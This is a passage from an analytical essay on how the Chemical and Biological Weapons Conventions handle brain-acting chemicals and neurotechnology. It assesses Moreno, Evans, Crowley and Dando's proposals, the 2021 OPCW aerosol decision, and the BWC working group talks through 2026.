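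These objections are mostly weak. The CWC has never depended on a complete list, and the decision doesn't cover medical use or devices not designed to cause harm. Shulgin also claimed that such chemicals fit none of the treaty's categories of chemical weapon, but the treaty covers chemicals that cause "temporary incapacitation". He was right, though, that the text does not say exactly which chemicals count as acting on the central nervous system, and many drugs have some effect on it.

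Shulgin's procedural objection is better. Explaining Russia's vote, he said the proposal changed the treaty and so had to go through Article XV, the amendment procedure, under which a single country can block a change by voting no. The sponsors answered that they were only interpreting the treaty, and Article VIII does let the members decide questions about it. Under the general law of treaties, a later agreement among the parties about what a treaty means counts in interpreting it. But the proposal is hard to describe as an agreement among the parties, because ten of them voted against it.

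Even supporters of the 2021 decision describe its legal force differently. The Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021) announced that members had voted to forbid this use in law enforcement. South Korea, another sponsor, said the decision "does not create any obligations" and only identified a common understanding. Both can be right if the treaty banned these aerosols before 2021, but Russia denies that it did.

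The decision leaves a good deal open:

- It covers only aerosols. A police force that put a sedative in a dart or in food would have to defend itself under the older wording of the treaty.
- Members based it on "the current state of scientific and technological progress". If chemists found a much safer sedative, a government could ask them to think again. France voted yes, but in its *Statement by the Delegation of the French Republic to the OPCW* (2021) it wanted an approach that could take future science into account.
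- It adds no new inspections or declarations. Shulgin complained that the proposal had no mechanism for carrying it out, and on this he had a point.
- It does not pronounce on the Moscow siege. The preamble refers to deaths from such aerosols in law enforcement but names no country.

Progress since then has been slow. The members told the scientific advisory board to keep following the subject and to report at least at each review conference, held about every five years to examine how the treaty is working. In its February 2023 report for one of these conferences, the board warned that new equipment for spreading riot-control agents over wide areas increasingly resembled military equipment, and that users could refill it with chemicals that act on the brain. According to OPCW (2024), the board still listed these chemicals only as a possible topic for a future working group. In April 2025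 it recommended considering a workshop on them before the next review conference, according to the *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025). A workshop could clarify the science but could not make Russia or China accept the decision.

How much of Evans and Moreno's complaint does the decision answer? For countries that accept it, most of it. Their main worry was a gas for use against gunmen among civilians, and a government can no longer make such a gas legal by calling the operation police work. The US State Department said that countries could not now "hide their work" on offensive aerosols behind law enforcement, according to Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*. (The headline is wrong, since these drugs are not nerve agents.)

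Iran and Russia voted against the 2021 decision. In its *Condition 10(C) Report* on compliance with the CWC, the US government explained that the effort was partly a response to concerns that both countries were pursuing these chemicals for offensive purposes. The United States had already rejected the development, stockpiling and use of these weapons in 2013, as Crowley and Dando report. Evans and Moreno don't mention this, although they were writing three years later and warned that rich democracies were still interested. If Russia repeated the Moscow operation, most of the 85 states that voted for the decision would probably call it a violation, and Russia would call it lawful policing.

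Tennison, Moreno and Giordano describe a more general form of this problem in *Social and Behavioral Sciences for National Security*, in which rules on brain research restrain the countries that follow them and may give others an advantage. That is a reason to want wider agreement, but a weak reason to build the gas, given how badly it worked as a nonlethal weapon in Moscow.

### The missing inspectors

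Evans and Moreno are correct that the BWC has no means of inspecting national facilities. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France can each veto action.

According to whistleblowers, the Soviet Union explored bioregulators as weapons in the 1980s, including some that might alter mood and thought, even though it was a member of the BWC. Crowley and Dando found no evidence that it developed or used such a weapon, and it is unclear whether all the research stopped after 1991. The treaty gave nobody the right to inspect for such work, although inspectors might not have found it anyway.

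The BWC's lack of inspectors matters less for the drugs in Moreno's main examples than he and Evans suggest. Fentanyl probably falls outside the BWC, so adding inspectors to that treaty would do little about it. The CWC covers fentanyl and has inspectors, but their routine visits focus on listed chemicals and large chemical plants, and fentanyl is not listed.

Crowley and Dando argue that controls on toxins and bioregulators are weaker, when coverage by both treaties should have made them stronger. They quote Julian Perry Robinson, a longtime scholar of these weapons, who thought the overlap let the people in charge of each treaty leave the problem to the other.

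Their best example is Syria, which in 2014 declared a factory for ricin, a poison from castor beans, as a chemical weapons production facility. The OPCW verified the factory's destruction. But Syria said it had disposed of the ricin before joining the CWC, so inspectors never verified what had happened to it. Syria also said the ricin was for medical purposes such as cancer research, which does not fit well with declaring the factory a weapons facility.

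In 2018 scientists from India's defense research organization and related bodies published a study of stinging plants that might serve "as future bio-weapon[s] for self-defense purposes". The BWC permits research on protection, such as antidotes and masks, but it has no exception for biological weapons that a country intends to use in self-defense. Finding the study required no inspection, but the BWC had no official whose job was to ask India what its scientists meant.

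Inspectors could recognize a munition filled with a sedative, but they would learn little about anyone's intentions from a laboratory or a stock of anesthetic.

### Oxytocin and interrogation

Tennison and Moreno base their legal objection to oxytocin, a hormone linked to trust, on Article II of the CWC. They reason that the article defines a chemical that can cause "temporary incapacitation" as toxic, and that using oxytocin to break down a suspect's psychological defenses "is therefore banned".

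Drugging a suspect does not breach the CWC merely because the drug is a toxic chemical. Anesthetics are toxic chemicals under the same definition, and surgeons use them legally every day. Tennison and Moreno would also have to show that interrogation is not a permitted purpose, or that the type and quantity of drug are inconsistent with that purpose. If police are questioning someone about a crime, their government will say this is law enforcement, which the CWC permits. The argument is stronger for soldiers questioning a captured enemy, though it is still unclear whether giving a prisoner a drug is a method of warfare.

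Oxytocin also probably does not incapacitate anyone, since a person who feels more trusting can still walk, talk and refuse to answer. Tennison and Moreno sensibly stress that nobody has come close to confirming that oxytocin works as a truth serum. But this does not help their legal argument, because the less the drug weakens a suspect's defenses, the harder it is to call the result incapacitation.

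The BWC might have offered better protection than the CWC against the use of oxytocin in interrogation, because oxytocin is a bioregulator and the BWC has no law-enforcement clause for an interrogator to invoke. A government could still claim a peaceful purpose, and since doctors use oxytocin in childbirth, a stock of it would not prove otherwise. The 2021 decision would not help if the interrogators used an injection or a pill.

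The Geneva Conventions deal with the problem more directly than the CWC, because they forbid coercing prisoners of war to get information, whether or not the coercion involves a chemical. Moreno acknowledged later in 2012, in The Scientist, that human rights law already prohibits many practices that exploit knowledge of the brain. For interrogation, the weakness he and Tennison identified is therefore mostly limited to the CWC, since other laws still apply.

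### Devices that act on the brain

In the same article, Moreno wrote that the weapons treaties already covered some drugs but that combining neuroscience with cyber and drone technology raised new questions. He later argued more firmly, with Tennison and Giordano, that some areas of brain science fall under the BWC and CWC but neurotechnologies do not. In *Redefining Neuroweapons*, DeFranco, DiEuliis and Giordano (2020) similarly distinguish chemicals, germs and toxins from newer techniques.

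The treaty texts support this for devices. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical must cause harm through chemical action, which a magnetic pulse or an ultrasound beam does not have. The Biological Weapons Convention does not cover them either, because they are not biological agents or toxins. A government could build a device that stunned people with magnetic fields without violating either treaty, though the general laws of war would still apply.

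The conventions do cover some of the newer techniques. DeFranco and colleagues discuss gene editing and nanoparticles as ways of modifying the nervous system. If an army used a virus to carry gene-editing molecules into the brain, the virus would be a biological agent and the BWC would ban it as a weapon. The CWC would cover nanoparticles that poisoned nerve cells. It would also ban spraying a sedative on enemy troops from a drone, just as it bans delivering one in an artillery shell.

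It is less clear that the two treaties are at fault for not covering devices. Neither was meant to cover magnets or computers, and most of the devices Tennison and colleagues describe, such as helmets that keep soldiers alert and links that let them control machines by thought, are for a country's own troops. Those devices raise questions about consent and safety that rewriting a ban on poison gas would not resolve. Evans and Moreno's definition of a neuroweapon also leaves out devices.

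## Moreno's proposals for international control and what became of them

Moreno first made proposals for the Pentagon and later turned to the treaties. In 2004 he wanted agencies such as DARPA to take outside advice on ethics. In 2012 he urged neuroscientists to help write international law, and in 2016 he and Nicholas Evans asked members of the Biological Weapons Convention to tell one another about their brain research. If adopted, only the 2012 proposal would lead to new prohibitions, while the others would mostly make research easier for outsiders to see and argue about.

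### From ethics panels to treaty reviews

In "DARPA on Your Mind", Moreno offered two options that he thought would work well together. One was a program that would pay scholars to study the ethics of brain science in national security. His model was genetics, where the US government's main funding program had set aside substantial money for ethics from the start. He thought the issues were clear enough for scholars to debate in journals and newspapers without knowing how a secret device worked. The other was an advisory panel inside DARPA and similar agencies. Its members would hold security clearances but would not be federal employees.

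The two options complement each other. Scholars without clearances can publish what they think but may be guessing about the programs, which cleared advisers can see but can't tell the public much about. Moreno gave neither group the power to stop a project, though, and an agency that picks its own advisers can choose people who are likely to agree with it.

According to Tennison, Moreno and Giordano in *Security threats versus aggregated truths*, the National Research Council recommended a more demanding process in 2014. Agencies would screen research proposals for ethical problems, examine the doubtful ones more closely, and monitor projects so that they could change course. The paper raises but does not answer the questions of which agencies should do this and who should choose the people.

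By 2012 some neuroscientists wanted their colleagues to pledge not to work on anything that might interest the security agencies. Moreno objected in The Scientist that researchers do not always know who is paying them. In the 1950s the CIA set up a front, the Society for the Study of Human Ecology, to fund research on hallucinogens and brainwashing, and the scientists it supported never learned where the money came from. Moreno added that other scientists would refuse the pledge because they consider such work patriotic. But he saw no reasonable objection to neuroscientists helping to draft international conventions that limit the use of neuroscience in conflict. In March 2012 Tennison and Moreno had cited as a precedent the nuclear scientists who opposed atomic weapons and contributed to the test-ban treaties of the 1960s.

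The nuclear test ban is an imperfect precedent. It was worth signing because governments could detect many nuclear tests from far away, but they cannot detect from abroad that a laboratory is testing a sedative. Moreno also did not say what the new conventions should forbid or who should call the negotiations.

Evans and Moreno made more specific proposals in 2016 for the BWC's review conference that November. They wanted members to disclose their "research interests and programs in cognitive neuroscience", and saw little reason for governments to hide such programs by, for example, housing them in defense organizations. They also wanted a detailed review of neuroscience, including related work in pharmacology and microbiology, to look for technologies that would conflict with the treaty.

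It is unclear whether disclosure would be compulsory, since Evans and Moreno would "require" transparency by "calling on" members to provide it. Their best-known example, the Moscow gas, also came out of pharmacology and anesthesia, so a country could disclose all its cognitive neuroscience programs without mentioning an aerosolized opioid. The review would have a better chance of identifying one. However, Evans and Moreno introduce it as a review under both treaties but describe it only for the BWC, which probably does not cover synthetic drugs like fentanyl.

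### Military money and university science

Moreno has long defended military funding of university research. He told Burke in 2006 that if the government could not give grants to university scientists, it would do the work itself, in secret. Tennison and Moreno repeated the argument in 2012, adding that a split between government and university scientists would undermine the public accountability the research now has. Yet in 2016 Evans and Moreno complained that a third of that year's money for the BRAIN project, the White House's brain-research initiative, was going through DARPA. They wrote that when science and security mix, security priorities "dominate the trajectory" of the science.

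Military money may be better spent in an open university laboratory than in a secret one, and still pull the field toward what soldiers want. Someone who believed both claims would let DARPA fund universities, insist that the scientists publish, and give civilian agencies most of the budget. Moreno does not state this position, but it fits nearly everything he wrote. His 2006 call for even more DARPA funding is hard to reconcile with it, because a bigger DARPA budget would worsen the problem he described in 2016 unless civilian funding grew faster.

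The history Moreno recounts also weakens the argument that a split between universities and the military would drive research underground. The institute where Harold Blauer died had a secret Army contract, and the CIA concealed its role behind a front organization. In both cases civilian scientists were working with the security agencies, and the work was still secret. Contact between universities and the military does not by itself keep research open, though rules about publishing results and naming the funder might.

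A boycott could also have more effect than Moreno allows. He and Tennison point out that civilian neuroscience has outpaced the military's, so the Pentagon might struggle to replace scientists who refused to help. But it could still read their papers, and it would need only a minority of scientists to cooperate.

A better argument against a boycott is that the same research may help patients. In *Neuroethics and the Third Offset Strategy*, written for the Neuroethics Blog in 2017, Moreno said that critics of militarized science have to thread "a moral needle" when the research promises prosthetics for severely disabled people. He was harsher about ethicists who ignore the military altogether, accusing them of "scholarly malpractice".

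### Objections to disclosure and review

A country with a secret weapons program can leave it out of its declaration, and the BWC has no inspectors to check. Disclosure would therefore prove little about the countries that worry people most. BWC members already exchange declarations, known as confidence-building measures, and some have trouble completing them. A BWC working group has been negotiating ways to strengthen the treaty since 2023. Its chair's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) states that these declarations "can complement but should not substitute for verification".

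Declarations do give other governments something to compare with scientific papers, purchases and whistleblowers' accounts. A government would also find it harder to explain a program it had left off its declaration than one it had never been asked to declare. Evans and Moreno also argue that the treaties survive on trust, which disclosure by countries with nothing to hide might increase a little. But they were too optimistic in writing that such openness "should not be difficult to achieve", because security agencies rely on secrecy to surprise adversaries with new technology, as Tennison, Moreno and Giordano explain.

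A government may also reject limits because its rivals might ignore them, a dilemma the same three authors acknowledge. Vision of Humanity's *Neuroweapons* sets out the reply that if every country reasons this way, they all pay for an arms race that leaves them worse off. Fear of having its troops disabled could even tempt a government to strike first. But countries might still break an agreement to avoid a race that would harm them all. Calmatives would be fairly easy to give up if they work as badly as Evans and Moreno think, but governments would probably resist limits on a brain implant that made soldiers much better at flying drones.

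Doctors, by contrast, worry about overregulation. *Innovations Dialogue 2025* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, warns that it could hurt legitimate medical research, especially if regulators overestimate the danger. It gives the example of Chile, which wrote "neurorights" into its constitution in 2021. Critics complained that terms such as "mental integrity" were too broad for courts to apply. *The Limits of Dual Use* (2018), published in Issues in Science and Technology, makes a related case against the term "dual use" and recommends that regulators name particular harmful uses in politics, security, intelligence and war.

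Evans and Moreno's measures would not stop anyone's research, so the objection mostly applies to rules that might come later. Still, most laboratories that study pain, sleep or memory do work that is dual use in some sense, and a form covering all of it would make the few relevant answers hard to find. A narrower question would be better for medicine and arms control. For instance, governments could ask one another whether anyone is developing aerosols of drugs that act on the brain.

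### The BWC talks since 2016

The 2016 review conference did not create the robust scientific review that Evans and Moreno had hoped for. According to the BWC Meeting of Experts' *Report of the 2019 Meeting of Experts on institutional strengthening* (2019), members agreed to meet every year and to seek progress on substantive issues at the first meeting, in December 2017. They also decided that the next review conference, due by 2021, should take account of new science, according to the final document of the BWC Review Conference (2022).

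That conference met a year late and achieved more. Its president, the Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, later said that it had broken "a 21-year-old deadlock", dating from the collapse in 2001 of talks on a legally binding protocol. Members set up the working group and gave it seven topics, including scientific developments, transparency, and compliance and verification. They also decided to develop a mechanism for reviewing science. The group had to agree by consensus. The conference urged it to finish before the end of 2025, but the group did not.

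On verification, the chair's draft of October 2025 would mostly create another working group. That group would consider inspections, mandatory declarations and investigations of suspected violations, and could propose legally binding measures. It would report to the review conference after next, expected in 2032, unless members called a special conference sooner. Evans and Moreno noted the lack of inspectors in 2016, and this timetable makes inspectors unlikely before the 2030s even if the talks succeed.

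The plans for scientific review are further along. They include a Review Group, a Reporting Committee and temporary working groups on particular subjects. At the August 2026 session, negotiators agreed that the Review Group would report to members every year, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by Richard Guthrie. Only the United States did not join a consensus on wording about geography and gender in the choice of experts.

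Early in the session, delegates refused to confirm in the main meeting some paragraphs they had accepted in informal talks. The chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, told them to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious. By the end of the week they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the text.

The talks were further from success than that figure suggests. The remaining text included some of the hardest disputes, such as when decisions would need consensus and how far countries may restrict exports of biological materials and equipment. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes the export question as deeply contested. Iran and Russia had objected to the draft's direction in recent sessions, and the United States had questions about making verification legally binding. Unless members adopt the whole report,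 none of them has to stand by the paragraphs already agreed. Bencini warned in August that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

The last scheduled session opened in Geneva on December 7, 2026, with five days to finish. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the delegates to reach consensus that week (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI boosting biological weapons threat*). He noted that the treaty still had no permanent body to assess science and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

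### Whether any state took up the neuroscience proposals

No BWC member appears to have proposed either of Evans and Moreno's measures. The main recommendations in the chair's 2025 draft do not mention neuroscience, and Guthrie's reports from August 2026 do not record anyone raising it. A government may have raised the idea at an earlier meeting, but there is little evidence of this.

The new arrangements would leave room for both measures. Under the draft, members would start reviewing their declaration forms at the 2027 conference and could add new ones. A temporary working group could study neuroscience. Some government would have to ask for them, though, and the request might look like an accusation. Russia has been pressing members to consider its proposal for declarations about military laboratories abroad, which suggests that a transparency measure can easily become a way to embarrass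 a rival.

In 2016 Evans and Moreno complained that concern about biology focused too narrowly on microbes and new pathogens. Ten years later this is still largely true. Meyer opened the August session by talking about viruses designed with artificial intelligence, and Guterres also warned about AI in December. The priority is defensible, since a pandemic, unlike a calmative, could kill millions of people.

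CWC members adopted a decision on brain-acting chemicals in 2021, but Evans and Moreno can take little credit for it. Twenty countries, including the United States and Britain, had already argued in a joint paper in 2015, a year before the Bulletin article, that the treaty's law-enforcement exemption should not cover aerosols of these chemicals.

Moreno's 2012 idea of new conventions has led to discussion but no treaty. UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025, and the OECD had adopted one in 2019. UNIDIR found that such efforts had so far left out military uses. It also suggested that neuroweapons may call for "more neuroscience-specific considerations" in the BWC and CWC, which is close to what Evans and Moreno wanted. But UNIDIR is a research institute, so governments would have to act on the suggestion.

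### Crowley and Dando's alternative

Malcolm Dando of the University of Bradford has worked on the same problem for about as long as Moreno, and published *Preventing the Future Military Misuse of Neuroscience* in 2007. Like Moreno, he wants neuroscientists to understand how others might misuse their work, but he is more doubtful about how much this can achieve. *The Limits of Dual Use* quotes his view that education is unlikely to "match the scale of the security problems" that advances in the life sciences will bring.

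In November 2025 Dando and his Bradford colleague Michael Crowley published *Preventing Weaponization of CNS-acting Chemicals: A Holistic Arms Control Analysis*. Espona (2026), reviewing the book in CBW Magazine, describes its "Holistic Arms Control" framework as a comprehensive response to the risk that chemicals acting on the central nervous system (CNS) will become weapons. The framework is holistic in that it draws on several bodies of law rather than one treaty. For example, Crowley and Dando want limits on the quantities of tear gas police use that also respect human rights law.

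Their requests to governments are narrower than the word "holistic" suggests. In the week the book came out, Crowley and Dando (2025) asked the CWC's members, in *Development and use of riot control agents*, to build on the 2021 decision. They want the OPCW to define "CNS-acting chemicals", publish an indicative list of those that cause concern, and monitor new science, and they want an expert group on the subject. They attribute the growing risk to advances in genomics, synthetic biology, pharmacology and neuroscience, and their statement does not mention AI.

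This plan is more practical than Evans and Moreno's because it concerns drugs that governments have actually tried to turn into weapons, under the treaty that clearly covers them. The OPCW also has inspectors and a scientific advisory board, whereas the BWC's support unit has three permanent posts and a fourth that runs until 2027. A definition and a list would answer part of Russia's complaint that the 2021 decision did not identify the chemicals it covered. A government might treat anything missing from the list as allowed, which is presumably why the proposed list is indicative.

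Crowley and Dando are probably too confident in calling the 2021 decision legally binding on all members, since even some of its sponsors don't accept this.

Better institutions do not guarantee enforcement either. At Ukraine's request, OPCW teams have investigated the alleged use of toxic chemicals there. In three reports, they recorded evidence that riot-control agents were used repeatedly, including in tear-gas grenades that drones dropped on Ukrainian positions, but they did not identify who was responsible. Russia denies using these agents and accuses Ukraine of using them. Crowley and Dando want the OPCW to send a fact-finding mission and then a team to identify the perpetrators.

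Crowley and Dando have had little more success than Moreno in getting governments to study chemicals that act on the brain. The OPCW's scientific advisory board recommended an expert group on these chemicals in February 2023, and the two were still asking for it in November 2025.
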